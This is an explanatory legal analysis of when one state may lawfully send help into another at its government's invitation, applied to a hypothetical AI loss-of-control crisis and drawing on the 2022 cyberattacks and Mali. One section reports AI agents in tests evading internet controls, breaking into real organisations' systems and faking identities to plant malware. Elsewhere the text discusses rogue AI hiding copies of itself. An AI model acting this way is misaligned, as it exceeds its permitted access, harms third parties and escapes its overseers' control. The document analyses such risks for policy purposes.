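# Intervention by invitation when an AI crisis incapacitates or compromises a government

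## What makes an invitation valid, and how an AI crisis could undermine it

In an intervention by invitation, one state (the intervening state) sends troops, technical teams or other official help into another (the host state) with the agreement of the host state's government. Lawyers call the military form "military assistance on request". Presidents or cabinets have usually invited friendly powers in during emergencies such as rebellions, coups or terrorist campaigns.

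An emergency caused by artificial intelligence (AI) would test the rule in a new way, because an AI system beyond human control might disable, split or influence the government whose consent makes foreign help lawful. Evidence on how the rule might apply comes from past invitations whose validity was open to dispute, and from recent research on how to respond when people lose control of an AI system.

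### The ban on force and the effect of consent

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any other state. *Use of Force* (2022), an interim report by a committee of the International Law Association, treats bloodless invasions as covered by the ban, along with foreign troops who stay after the host withdraws its consent.

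The same operation can be lawful if the host agrees. The best-known judicial statement of this rule, made almost in passing, is in paragraph 246 of the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, known as *Nicaragua*. Nicaragua had sued the United States for arming and training the contras, rebels who were fighting its government in the 1980s. The judges rejected the idea that an opposition group's request could justify foreign help. They wrote that intervention was already "allowable at the request of the government of a State", and that if the opposition could also invite it, any state could intervene in another's affairs at any moment.

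That sentence concerns the principle of non-intervention, which bars coercive interference in another state's affairs, and bears only indirectly on the ban on force. It lets governments, but not their opponents, invite intervention. The judges did not explain how to tell the two apart when both claim to govern, since the case did not require it.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out a more general rule in its articles on state responsibility, completed in 2001. Under Article 20, a state's valid consent to a given act by another state removes the wrongfulness of that act towards the consenting state, as long as the act stays within the limits of the consent. The rule extends well beyond military action, and the commission's everyday examples include transit through a state's airspace and official investigations on its soil. This matters for AI crises because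 much of the useful help might be technical and never amount to force, such as foreign specialists working inside a ministry's network or a remote operation against servers in the host state. Consent also removes the wrongfulness of such help where it would otherwise infringe the host's sovereignty.

Lawyers still disagree about why consent has this effect. One view is that the ban on force does not apply, because troops whom a government has asked for do not act against its territory or independence. The other is that the ban does apply and consent excuses the breach. Article 20 fits the second view better, because the commission put it in a chapter of defences, alongside self-defence and necessity. But the second view faces a difficulty that the first avoids, because Article 26 of the same text rules out any such defence for conduct that conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic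 that states cannot contract out of it. The ban on aggression is a standard example of such a norm.

The choice may also affect who bears the burden of proof. A state that pleads a defence must prove it, and the commission remarked that often only that state knows the relevant facts. On either view, an intervening state would be wise to keep good evidence of its invitation.

### The five conditions

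Article 20 applies only to "valid" consent, and other rules determine whether consent is valid. Together, the commission's commentary and the association's report give five conditions for validity.

Consent has to come from someone with the authority to give it, and who that is depends on what is being consented to. Only the head of a diplomatic mission can let the local police into an embassy, but allowing a foreign military base is a different kind of decision. When Belgium sent troops to the newly independent Congo in 1960, it was unclear whether a regional authority could consent or only the central government could. The commission pointed out that a state may be responsible for what a regional authority does, but that this does not settle whether the authority can invite a foreign army. If the person who consented had no authority, the commission also asks whether the intervening state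 knew this or should have known it.

The consent must be clear, meaning that the state has actually expressed it. An intervening state cannot argue that the host would have agreed if it had been possible to ask. But a state can express consent through conduct as well as words. In 1910 the Indian nationalist V. D. Savarkar, a prisoner of the British, escaped from a ship at Marseille, and a French gendarme helped the British recapture him. An arbitral tribunal decided in 1911 that the gendarme's conduct amounted to implicit consent by France. It is uncertain how far this reasoning extends. Help with one arrest seems a weak precedent for inferring consent to an air campaign, and the International Law Association's committee listed both tacit and covert consent among the points it had yet to work through.

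A state must also consent freely. Error, fraud, corruption or coercion can each invalidate its consent. The Nuremberg Tribunal found that Austria had not consented to Germany's 1938 annexation, and added that coerced consent would not have excused it. Of the four defects, coercion is the one that recurs in the history of governments under outside control, from Hungary and Afghanistan to Venezuela, but in an AI crisis fraud and error may matter as much.

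The validity of consent also depends on when it is given. The association's committee required consent before the operation. The International Law Commission also accepted consent given while the conduct is under way, but both treated approval after the event differently. In the commission's scheme, later approval is a waiver, which means the host loses its right to complain but the operation does not become lawful in retrospect. Consent can be ad hoc, given for one operation when the need arises, or given in advance, in a treaty written before any crisis. Either state can propose the operation, since the committee counted operations that the intervening state proposed and the host accepted.

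In the *Nicaragua* case, a late request did little to justify an intervention. The United States argued that it was helping El Salvador defend itself against Nicaragua, but El Salvador first made its request public in August 1984, about three years after the American activities had begun. The International Court of Justice took the timing as evidence that El Salvador had not behaved in 1981 like a state under armed attack, though it drew no strict legal conclusion from the dates. The request was for collective self-defence, which has its own rules, so the case is only a parallel to an ordinary invitation.

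Finally, the intervening state has to stay within the limits of what the host agreed to. Permission for commercial aircraft to cross a country does not cover aircraft carrying troops, and permission to station troops for a fixed period does not cover a longer stay. But not every breach of the agreement puts the intervening state outside the host's consent. In the commission's example, a visiting force that fails to pay the agreed rent for its barracks commits a wrong, but this does not make it an army of occupation.

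Even valid consent has two further limits. It binds only the state that gave it, so one country's permission does not make it lawful to infringe another's rights. An operation involving an AI system that runs on servers in four countries could therefore need four invitations. Consent also cannot set aside the law of armed conflict or human rights law where these apply.

### Why consent is the least contested basis

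The International Law Association's committee called it an "uncontested" starting point that consent can supply a legal basis for military operations across borders. A state with a valid invitation does not need to show that there was an armed attack or get authorisation from the UN Security Council. Self-defence requires an armed attack, and the International Court of Justice rejected the United States' claim of self-defence in 1986 because it found no armed attack by Nicaragua on El Salvador, Honduras or Costa Rica. An AI system that nobody controls would fit this requirement badly, since there may be no hostile state behind it and perhaps no intention to attack. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto authorisation, and two of them, the United States and China, are home to most of the leading AI developers.

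This agreement covers only the principle. France relied on consent for its deployment in Mali, as did Russia in Crimea. An earlier committee of the same association found the court's statements deceptively brief, because they leave open who may consent, how to establish that consent exists and what happens when the host withdraws it. The Institut de droit international, a similar body, has tried twice to write the rules down, in a controversial 1975 resolution on civil wars and a 2011 resolution limited to situations short of civil war.

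Two states can both accept that a government may invite foreign troops and still disagree about whether a particular invitation is valid. Some lawyers identify the government by its effective control of the country, while others give more weight to recognition abroad or to democratic legitimacy. This disagreement does little harm when everyone knows who the government is, but an AI crisis could make that uncertain.

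### What loss of control means

The technical vocabulary is also unsettled. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions of "loss of control" from laws, research papers and expert statements and found no common one. Some definitions require an AI more intelligent than humans, while others require only a sufficiently capable machine. They also differ on whether people can regain control. A definition from RAND, an American research institute, covers situations in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results.

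*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses a narrower definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. In the broader sense, loss of control means that people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system that acts on its own. The broader sense is more useful for questions of consent because a government may well want foreign help before regaining control becomes extremely costly.

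Severity still matters, and Stix and colleagues offer a way to grade it. They placed twelve scenarios from the literature on two scales, one for how many people an event harms and how badly, and one for how hard it is to stop. From these they derived three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and of maximum severity, such as human extinction. The law of invitation matters almost entirely in bounded cases, because a government can probably manage a deviation alone, and extinction would leave no government to request help or provide it.

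Gruetzemacher divides the response that foreign states would help with into containment, which cuts the AI off from what it needs to operate, and neutralisation, which removes the threat for good. Containment can mean isolating a single facility. In worse cases it means shutting down data centres or parts of the network, and at the extreme, switching off power and industrial production, which would do enormous harm to the population. Neutralisation has to come before anyone lifts these measures, because an AI that has only lost its connections may start up again when they return, for instance from copies it might have hidden on ordinary consumer devices.

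A casual invitation looks inadequate when this list is compared with the fifth condition. A host that asks foreign engineers to clean one government network has not agreed to a regional blackout, and it may not have agreed to let them stay for months to hunt for dormant copies of the AI.

Gruetzemacher also concedes that an incident may begin in a single state, but that AI systems entrench themselves across borders, and dealing with that will require "either coordination or unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty". He says this in a passage on scope and sets the geopolitical implications aside. If he is right, one country cannot lawfully handle a widespread incident by itself unless the others agree or some other legal basis exists. Invitation is the simplest legal form such agreement can take.

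### How far real incidents have gone

In July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, several OpenAI models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. An alert led OpenAI to start an investigation on 19 July, eight days after the models first got into Hugging Face's servers, and the investigators did not connect the two events until the next day. OpenAI stopped the tests, quarantined the main model and called the incident a "warning shot".

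The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes how three Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. The cause was more mundane than at OpenAI, as someone had left internet access open by mistake while the models' instructions described the environment as a simulation. Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape, although one model carried on after recognising that its target was real. The earliest intrusion dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

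On a single day in August, OpenAI and the UK's AI safety laboratory disclosed more cases. One agent had faked identities to plant malware, and another had broken into a real website (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). The European Commission took up the July cases as a matter of company regulation. In early December it was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

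These incidents look like deviations on the scale of Stix and colleagues, because the companies ended them and the damage was limited. They still raise two problems for a law that depends on requests. Victims did not always know that they had been hacked, let alone by an AI, and a state in that position would not know that it needed to ask for help. An agent that can invent identities may also be able to fabricate the person making the request.

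### Paralysed, divided and compromised governments

A government is paralysed when it cannot decide or communicate. It is divided when rival parts of it each claim to speak for the state, and compromised when an outside power or an AI shapes its decisions. No AI crisis has yet paralysed, divided or compromised a government, so applying the law to one means inferring from rules that lawyers developed with human disputes in mind.

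A paralysed government may be unable to give the clear consent that a valid invitation requires. Suppose that failing networks cut ministers off from one another and from their embassies, and that a neighbouring state could isolate the data centres responsible. The neighbour may be quite certain that the ministers would agree, but this has no legal value because the International Law Commission does not accept presumed consent. Gruetzemacher notes that some kinds of loss of control could unfold faster than people can decide, and consent given a week after the intervention only waives the host's complaint. A junior official who still has a working telephone can express consent, but may have no authority to give it. The obvious remedy is a treaty that gives consent in advance, provided its drafters anticipated the crisis and described it.

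A divided government can give conflicting answers about whether it consents to intervention. For example, a president might invite a foreign team to shut down the national network while the cabinet orders the team to stay out, each side insisting that the other is acting on information an AI has fabricated. The *Nicaragua* judgment offers little help in this case because it gives the power to invite to the government, and the two sides disagree about who counts as the government.

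A compromised government is harder to recognise than an incapacitated one, because the right minister may still issue the invitation in the proper form. If an AI deceived the minister about what was happening, the consent may be defective because of error or fraud. Forgery is legally simpler. If no minister sent the message, the state has not consented, and the remaining issue is whether the intervening state should have detected the forgery.

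The worst case is a refusal procured by an AI, because the rules on defective consent can invalidate consent but cannot turn a refusal into permission. Even a foreign state convinced that an AI had dictated the refusal would need another legal basis to act. Without one, it would commit the kind of sovereignty violation that Gruetzemacher gave as the alternative to coordination.

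## Costa Rica, Albania and Montenegro in 2022: inviting foreign technical help after cyberattacks

Within about five months in 2022, hackers disabled large parts of the government computer systems of Costa Rica, Albania and Montenegro, and all three governments accepted foreign help. The cases show what a government asks for when its networks fail and on what terms foreigners work inside them. None was a loss of control over AI, because people carried out the attacks and the governments could still make decisions and communicate.

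### Costa Rica

Conti, a criminal gang reportedly based in Russia, began its attack on Costa Rica on 17 April 2022. It used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and threatened to publish stolen tax records. The attack disabled the finance ministry's systems for filing taxes and clearing customs. On 31 May another gang, Hive, attacked the social security fund, which provides most of the country's health care, and the fund had to shut down its critical systems, including digital medical records. According to *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, a case file from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, the two gangs targeted 27 public institutions.

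Costa Rica's government refused to pay the ransom. It reopened the customs system on 24 June after two months offline (EY, *Costa Rica reopens Customs Information System*, 2022). The health platforms were also offline for about two months, according to a Costa Rican official's slides (Council of Europe, *Costa Rica, breve reseña sobre el incidente, tratamiento y respuesta*), and hospitals fell behind with surgery and appointments. Teachers missed their pay, and a trade chamber put the losses in the first 48 hours at $125 million.

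The attack came during a change of president. The outgoing president, Carlos Alvarado, said it was meant to threaten the country's stability during the handover, according to The Record's *Costa Rica's new president declares state of emergency after Conti ransomware attack* (2022). His successor, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency on 8 May, his first day in office. This allowed him to hire outside experts without waiting for the legislature, according to teiss' *Costa Rica declares national emergency amid Conti cyberattacks*. A country whose law doesn't allow this could lose time in an AI crisis, particularly if its parliament could not meet.

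The United States, Israel, Spain and Microsoft all helped, and much of their help did not require entering a Costa Rican network. Spain's national cryptology centre gave advice and donated licences for microCLAUDIA, a tool that analyses ransomware samples and "vaccinates" computers against them. The three governments also sent weekly data for recognising attacks, according to Diálogo Américas' *Costa Rica under Cyberattack by Russian Conti Gang*.

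Accounts of the early American help differ. A June 2022 Associated Press story, carried by Exemplars in Global Health as *Costa Rica under assault is a troubling test case on ransomware attacks*, mentioned only some technical assistance through an information-sharing programme. In March 2023 a US official said Washington had "immediately deployed a team of U.S. experts" (Defense One, 2023). Both accounts can be true if the team was small, but the official was speaking a year later, at the launch of a much larger programme.

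Costa Rica's clearest public request for help led to that programme. The United States committed $25 million after Chaves asked for help directly, according to The Record (2023). The State Department was to run the programme and pay for training, equipment and a permanent centre for detecting and answering attacks on government systems. In August 2023 the US military command for Latin America added $9.8 million over three years for a similar centre at the security ministry, according to U.S. Southern Command's *Partnership with Costa Rica to Establish Cyber Security* (2023). Chaves's request therefore concerned rebuilding, and it led to a programme almost a year after the attack began.

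### Albania

Albania shelters about 3,000 members of an Iranian opposition group, the Mujahedeen-e-Khalq. Hackers working for Iran got into the Albanian government's network about 14 months before they did any visible damage and read official email for much of that time, according to CCDCOE's *Homeland Justice operations against Albania (2022)*. Iran denied involvement.

On 15 July 2022 the hackers released ransomware. When defenders responded, the hackers switched the next day to a "wiper", which destroys data. AKSHI, the agency that runs Albania's state systems, then isolated all government infrastructure. The Council of Europe's *Threats, trends and impact of ransomware attacks in Albania* (2022), an Albanian presentation to an international workshop, says the wiper reached only 10% of systems. Most of the outage therefore resulted from AKSHI's emergency decision to isolate the infrastructure.

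The attack seriously disrupted Albania because the country provided about 95% of its government services online and had closed its in-person counters in May, as bne IntelliNews' *Albania cuts diplomatic ties with Iran over cyberattack that downed government sites* reported. The Albanian Government announced that services were back after almost four weeks, with 1,214 of 1,225 available. On 7 September it broke off diplomatic relations with Iran over the attack. Two days later a second attack hit the police system that records border crossings, and the police took their systems offline for several days.

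Private firms were among the first to help. By 18 July AKSHI was working with Microsoft and a consultancy, Jones International Group, according to The Record's *Albania shuts down government websites, services due to wide ranging cyberattack* (2022). Microsoft (2022) wrote that the Albanian government had engaged Microsoft's response team to lead the investigation. By early September American officials had been "on the ground" for weeks, helping with recovery and the investigation, according to the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on Iran's Cyberattack Against Albania* (2022). Albania considered invoking NATO's collective defence clause but decided against it.

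A US military team also spent three months in Albania on a "hunt-forward" operation. C4ISRNET's *US sent hunt-forward team to Albania in wake of Iranian cyberattacks* (2023) describes these operations as defensive and carried out at the invitation of foreign officials. A team looks for intruders and weaknesses that the host's own defences have missed. By March 2023 the US had sent such teams 44 times, to 22 countries.

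According to U.S. Cyber Command's *Committed Partners in Cyberspace* (2023), the Americans worked beside Albanian staff and searched only networks that Albania had chosen and opened to them. They handed over their findings but left Albania to remove the threats. They could take what they had learned back to the United States only with Albania's permission. This is the command's own account, and it includes praise from Albanian officials. However, a spokesperson would not tell The Record how many networks the team had examined, or what kind.

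A distinction from the law of humanitarian aid helps describe this arrangement. Veber (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Humanitarian Assistance*, separates "strategic" consent, a state's general agreement to receive aid, from "operational" consent to a particular kind of aid in a particular place. Her subject is aid from international organisations, and one of her examples is Yemen, where the World Food Programme suspended food deliveries in 2019 in a dispute over its use of fingerprints and iris scans.

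Albania's invitation to the team resembles strategic consent, and its choice of networks resembles operational consent. A government in an AI crisis could likewise admit a foreign team at once, then approve access to each network or any shutdown as needed. But it would still need to be able to answer the team's requests.

### Montenegro

In August 2022 Montenegro's government lost a vote of no confidence and stayed on as a caretaker. At about the same time, a cyberattack began that infected 150 workstations in ten state institutions, according to Reuters' *Montenegro blames criminal gang for cyber attacks on government* (2022). Parliament, the courts and public enterprises lost systems. Some reports said the attack had crippled water and electricity systems, but the Associated Press said only that it had put them at high risk.

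In September, Stojanovic's *Montenegro wrestles with massive cyberattack, Russia blamed* described a government headquarters with its computers unplugged and its internet switched off. The defence minister said the trouble had lasted about 20 days. Cyber experts, including a team from the FBI, the US federal police, had advised officials to go offline, he said, according to NBC News' *Montenegro wrestles with massive cyberattack; Russia blamed*. Albania had cut off its systems on its own initiative, whereas Montenegro's government made that decision partly on foreign advice.

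Montenegro's invitation was unusually explicit. On 1 September 2022, the minister of public administration, Maraš Dukaj, wrote on Twitter that FBI staff were already in the country on his initiative and at his invitation. The Record's *FBI and French officials arrive in Montenegro to investigate ransomware attack* (2022) reproduced the message and reported that France had sent experts from its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. CSIS's *Russia Aims at Montenegro* reports that the visitors helped local teams on site with forensics and incident response.

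Consent to foreign investigators therefore came, at least in public, from one minister in a government that had lost parliament's support. The interior ministry also welcomed the FBI team, so the minister was not acting alone, and the case is weak evidence of what a caretaker minister may authorise when a colleague objects.

Montenegro's government disagreed about who had attacked it. The prime minister, Dritan Abazović, at first called the attack politically motivated, according to Security Affairs' *Unprecedented cyber attack hit State Infrastructure of Montenegro*. CBS News' *Montenegro officials point fingers at Russia for massive cyberattack* reported that the national security agency blamed Russia without giving evidence. Dukaj then blamed a criminal gang called Cuba ransomware. Abazović dismissed the security agency's view as "politically motivated and premature" and insisted that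 the attackers' motive was money.

The foreign investigators did not establish who attacked Montenegro. *Public Attribution of Cyber Intrusions by Small States* (Bogićević, 2026) says that officials found the final technical reports of early 2023 inconclusive, and that Montenegro never issued a formal finding. It contrasts this with the Albanian government's united message, and argues that alliances and domestic politics influenced both countries' accusations more than technical evidence did.

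Montenegro could invite help without knowing who had attacked it, which is an advantage of consent over self-defence. A government could likewise ask foreign specialists to investigate if it suspected an AI but could not prove it. But disagreement about the cause could also lead to disagreement about the invitation, for instance if some ministers suspected that the AI belonged to the country offering to help.

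### Why these are the closest precedents

Most of the disputed invitations that lawyers study involve soldiers and a struggle over who governs. In these three cases the damage was digital, the governments stayed in power, and the foreigners who came were mainly investigators and engineers. The early response to a loss of control over AI might be similar. Albania isolated its systems and Montenegro went offline, both small-scale versions of what Gruetzemacher calls containment.

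The cases also give some idea of how long foreign teams might stay. Albania restored its online services in under a month, but the Americans spent three more months searching for hidden intruders. The first clean-up did not protect other networks, since the police system hit in September was separate from the one attacked in July. An AI that had copied itself widely would presumably take longer to find.

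### Help that a state might need after losing control of an AI

Gruetzemacher's measures go well beyond what foreign helpers did in 2022. The table applies the general rules to five kinds of help a state might want from another. No court has applied these rules to an AI crisis.

| Help from another state | In the 2022 cases | Unlawful without the host's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic teams on site | American and French officials did this work | Yes. A state may not conduct official investigations on another's territory uninvited |
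| Shutting down computing sites | Albania and Montenegro took their own systems offline | Yes if foreign officials do it on site. Most states would probably say the same of a remote shutdown |
| Cutting network links | The hosts cut their own | Yes if foreign officials do it inside the host state. Generally no if a state only blocks traffic on its own territory |
| Remote operations on infected machines | No reported example | Disputed |
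| Guards or troops | None reported | Yes, under the ban on force |

A state may send money, advice or warnings without first showing that it has a valid invitation. Spain likewise broke no rule by donating software licences.

A private firm's operation counts as a state's own if the firm acts on that state's instructions or under its direction or control (Schmitt 2020, *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*). Microsoft's engineers in Albania worked for the Albanian government. If they had entered the same network on the US government's orders, the United States would have needed Albania's consent. This rule could matter a great deal in an AI crisis, because the company that built the system may be the most useful helper and may be acting under its home government's direction.

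The help might also include another AI. Gruetzemacher discusses a proposal by Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, for a "hunter/killer" AI that would track down the rogue system and delete it. Gruetzemacher warns that this AI would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target. Schmitt argues that when a military unit uses an autonomous tool, its state is responsible for the operation whether or not the unit foresaw the consequences. So if an intervening state released the AI into one ministry's network and it spread to a hospital's, that state would be responsible. In Albania the host named each network beforehand, but that limit would be hard to keep with a tool that follows its target from one network to another.

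### The dispute over remote entry

Remote operations are the hardest entry in the table because states disagree about what sovereignty forbids in cyberspace. France and the African Union take the strictest view, that one state's unauthorised access to computer infrastructure in another is unlawful even if harmless. Kurosaki (2026) adds in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* that Austria extended this reasoning to industrial espionage in 2024, after an attack on its foreign ministry.

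Most Western states, along with Japan, accept that sovereignty is a binding rule but hold that a remote operation breaches it only by causing physical damage or loss of functionality, or by interfering with inherently governmental functions. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of cyber law, takes the same view. Japan relies on this threshold in its active cyberdefence framework, which authorises "remote access and neutralization measures". These are close to what a state would want to use against a rogue AI on foreign servers.

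Britain goes further and denies that any such rule exists yet. It relies on the older ban on intervention, which covers only coercive acts. In 2020 Schmitt found no other state that had publicly taken this position, and he considered it the weaker one. The United States has avoided a clear answer, saying in 2021 only that a cyber operation may violate international law "in certain circumstances".

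Suppose a foreign agency finds a dormant copy of an AI on a private laptop and deletes it remotely, without asking the state where the laptop is. France would consider the entry alone a breach. Japan probably would not, because the laptop still works and the state's functions continue. If the copy is on a tax ministry's server and removing it takes the tax system down, Japan probably would call that a breach. Britain would ask whether the agency had coerced the state on a matter that was the state's to decide. That might be the case if the state had already refused to disconnect the server.

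Kurosaki believes that the law is moving towards the strict view, partly because governments now regard their own AI models and training data as assets to protect. He points out that if states tolerate harmless intrusions into other countries' networks, they have little legal ground to complain when someone steals a model without damaging anything. The argument is plausible, but part of it is a forecast. He concedes that customary law is not decided by majority vote, and the United States and Britain, whose practice matters a lot here, have not changed their positions. He is also writing about spies and saboteurs, and a government that wants strict protection against them may still want an exception for emergencies.

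On Schmitt's account, a cyber operation generally breaches international law only if it is attributable to a state. An AI that nobody controls could therefore spread through a country's networks without any state having violated that country's sovereignty. Yet a foreign agency that entered those networks to remove the AI might well violate it.

An operation that the host has validly authorised is lawful towards it on all of these views, so consent avoids the dispute. The United States asks for an invitation before a hunt-forward mission even though it has not accepted the strict rule. This practice is weak evidence of what it believes the law requires, because its teams need the host to provide access and staff anyway.

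### What a working government made possible

In each case, someone in office could decide to accept help and communicate that decision. Costa Rica changed presidents during the crisis, but only one person held the office at any time. Dukaj could announce his invitation on Twitter and appear on state television while government websites were down. If an AI had also disrupted the public networks, he might have been unable to reach the FBI, and the FBI might have been unable to verify that a message came from him.

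The three governments also kept control of the most drastic measures. Albanian and Montenegrin officials took their systems offline, and Albania's staff had to remove whatever the American team found. This arrangement works only if the host still has people who can do this work. None of the three cases is a precedent for a foreign team taking over a ministry's network because nobody there can run it.

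No one with a rival claim to govern told the foreigners to leave in any of the three countries. Montenegro came closest, because members of its caretaker cabinet contradicted one another in public, but they were disagreeing about whom to blame. If another minister had ordered the FBI out, the Americans would have had to decide which minister spoke for Montenegro.

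## Mali from 2012: an interim government invites France and a later junta withdraws consent

There was considerable doubt about who governed Mali, unlike the three countries that asked for help during the cyberattacks of 2022. France sent troops to Mali in January 2013 at the request of an interim president who had taken office after a coup and had lost control of the north. A later military government told the French troops to leave and brought in Russian forces, who were still fighting there in late 2026.

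### The coup and the loss of the north

Early in 2012 the National Movement for the Liberation of Azawad (MNLA), a Tuareg separatist group, began capturing towns in northern Mali. On 22 March soldiers overthrew President Amadou Toumani Touré, arguing that the country had to fight the rebellion more effectively. Two weeks later the MNLA declared the north the independent state of Azawad. Islamist groups linked to al-Qaeda were fighting in the same region, but they wanted to control the whole of Mali (Kritsiotis, Corten and Fox, *Intervention by Invitation*, 2023).

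At first, outsiders did not accept either the soldiers or the rebels as representing the country. The African Union suspended Mali. ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, barred Mali from its decision-making bodies, imposed sanctions and promised to help defend the country's territory once constitutional rule returned. On 26 March the UN Security Council condemned the mutinous soldiers and the rebels in the same statement.

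ECOWAS then negotiated an agreement with the coup leaders on steps to restore constitutional order. Dioncounda Traoré became interim president, and a government of national unity followed. Neither took office through an election. In September 2012 the Malian authorities asked ECOWAS for help recovering the north and fighting terrorism, but ECOWAS had already asked the Security Council to authorise a force.

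### What the Security Council authorised

On 20 December 2012, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2085, which authorised an African-led mission, AFISMA, to deploy for an initial year and take "all necessary measures", the UN's usual wording for permission to use force. AFISMA's tasks included helping the Malian authorities recover the north from terrorist and other armed groups. The resolution did not authorise France to use force.

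AFISMA was not ready when the Islamist groups began a large offensive around the turn of the year. On 10 January 2013 the Council's members issued a press statement again calling on states to help Mali's army against terrorists. France launched Operation Serval the next day, and Chad took part.

In its letter to the UN, France relied on a request from Traoré and described terrorists who threatened Mali's "territorial integrity and very existence". In public, the French foreign minister cited the request from Mali's "legitimate government", called the operation self-defence, and claimed that UN resolutions obliged capable states to support the fight. The resolutions imposed no such obligation. Self-defence was also doubtful, because on the traditional view a state must be responsible for the armed attack. The request was therefore France's best legal argument.

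France did not present the operation as a war against secession, and it had a legal reason for caution. Corten, who wrote the book's chapter on Mali, argues that outsiders should stay neutral when part of a population tries to break away without foreign backing, because a state's people have a right to decide its form themselves. He cites the International Court of Justice's opinion on Kosovo, which confined the principle of territorial integrity to relations between states. On that reasoning, separatists do not breach international law merely by declaring independence. ECOWAS, by contrast, called the MNLA's declaration of independence void and threatened force to keep Mali whole. The question became less pressing when the MNLA gave up its claim to independence and sided with the French.

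Other governments mostly welcomed the operation. ECOWAS leaders expressed "immense gratitude" to France. The African Union, which had suspended Mali less than a year earlier, was also satisfied, though it cited Resolution 2085 and the right of self-defence alongside the Malian request. In Resolution 2100 of April 2013, the Security Council welcomed the action France had taken "at the request of the transitional authorities of Mali" and authorised France to use force from then on, but only in support of UN troops.

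### Why states accepted Traoré's request

Traoré's government had lost a great deal of territory but still held the capital and a substantial part of the country. In Corten's view, lost territory becomes a serious problem for an invitation only when the government has no power left at all, as in Somalia in 1992, and Traoré's government easily met that low minimum.

Recognition explains more. By October 2012 the Security Council had welcomed the unity government, and its members had expressed support for Traoré's work. He also had no serious competitor, because the MNLA wanted to secede from Mali and no state was likely to accept the al-Qaeda groups as Mali's government.

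The timing poses a difficulty because Traoré had been in office for months when ECOWAS and the Council settled on a resolution, and his standing did not visibly improve in the three weeks before France acted. Corten infers that in December the Council did not think the interim authorities could issue a valid invitation, and that in January it changed its position for practical reasons. But he admits it is hard to tell whether ECOWAS sought authorisation out of legal conviction or for political reasons. If the reasons were political, states may have believed all along that Traoré could invite help and still preferred a resolution, in which case their legal position did not change.

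Another explanation is the terrorist threat. France, ECOWAS and the Council stressed that the enemy included terrorists, some of them from abroad. This fits the purpose-based approach, under which an invitation in a civil war is valid only for certain aims. Corten accepts much of this reasoning but prefers to look at an operation's "object and effects", since a state's real intentions are hard to prove. The effects in Mali were mixed, since the operation drove back the Islamists but also ended the attempted secession and restored some of Bamako's authority in the north.

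The aim also cannot explain why Traoré's request in particular counted. If a provincial governor had asked France to fight the same terrorists, France would have had the same aim but a much weaker case.

The Council's support is hard to separate from the other explanations. A press statement is not an authorisation, though Corten thinks this one could hardly mean anything except approval. Resolution 2100 came three months after the operation began, so it could not have been France's initial legal basis. Both texts treated helping the Malian authorities as legitimate, which made it difficult to argue that those authorities had no right to ask for help.

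Traoré most plausibly qualified to invite France because he ran what remained of the state and nobody with foreign backing claimed his office. The Council's support then removed most of the doubt about his authority, and the terrorist threat gave other governments little reason to question it. Mali is therefore weak evidence about a crisis in which two people with foreign backing both claim to be president.

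The Mali case does show how much legal weight an invitation gains from the inviter's official position. Corten argues that an invitation from a state's official government carries a strong presumption of legality, so objectors must show what is wrong with it. Lawyers who regard consent as a defence would put the burden on the intervening state instead. In practice, nobody pressed France very hard to prove that Traoré was entitled to invite it.

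### A junta expels the French and invites the Russians

Soldiers seized power again in 2020 and 2021. The new military rulers expelled French and UN troops and turned to Russia for support (Osborn and Peverieri, Reuters, 2026). Mali ended its defence agreements with France in 2022.

Fighters from the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary company, arrived in late 2021, before the French had left. In June 2025 Wagner handed its operations to the Africa Corps, a unit under Russia's defence ministry. According to allAfrica's *Mali Remains Strategic for Russia Despite Heavy Losses, Investigator Says* (2026), leaked Russian death records list 349 of these fighters killed in Mali between September 2023 and September 2026. Lou Osbourn, who tracks Russian deployments, estimated that this was more than a tenth of the force, but still thought Russia was unlikely to leave.

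The government that invited the Russians has been under heavy pressure. On 25 April 2026 Tuareg separatists and JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, attacked across the country and killed the defence minister, Sadio Camara. The Russians withdrew from the northern city of Kidal by the next morning. They and the Malian army returned on 6 October without a fight, after the separatists had pulled out, according to allAfrica's *Malian Army Retakes Strategic City of Kidal After Tuareg Separatists Withdraw* (2026).

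A JNIM blockade has made supplying the capital a military operation. In September, more than 900 fuel tankers entered Bamako under escort, according to an analysis of the Africa Corps in allAfrica's *Mali* (2026). By then, the transitional president, Assimi Goïta, had been in power for nearly six years without an election, according to a separate report on the national holiday, allAfrica's *Mali* (2026).

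None of this changed Russia's account of why its troops were there. A few days after the April attacks, a reporter asked the Kremlin about a purported demand from the insurgents that Russia leave. A spokesman replied that Russian forces would stay, according to Reuters' *Kremlin says Russian forces will stay in Mali 'to fight extremism'* (2026). TRT Afrika quoted him as saying that their presence was "due to the need identified by the current government".

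The answer is self-interested, but its legal point is sound, though limited. Because rebels cannot invite foreign troops, they cannot cancel a government's invitation either. France benefited from that rule in 2013, when it relied on an invitation from an interim president who had not been elected to the post, and Russia has benefited from it since.

### How a state withdraws consent

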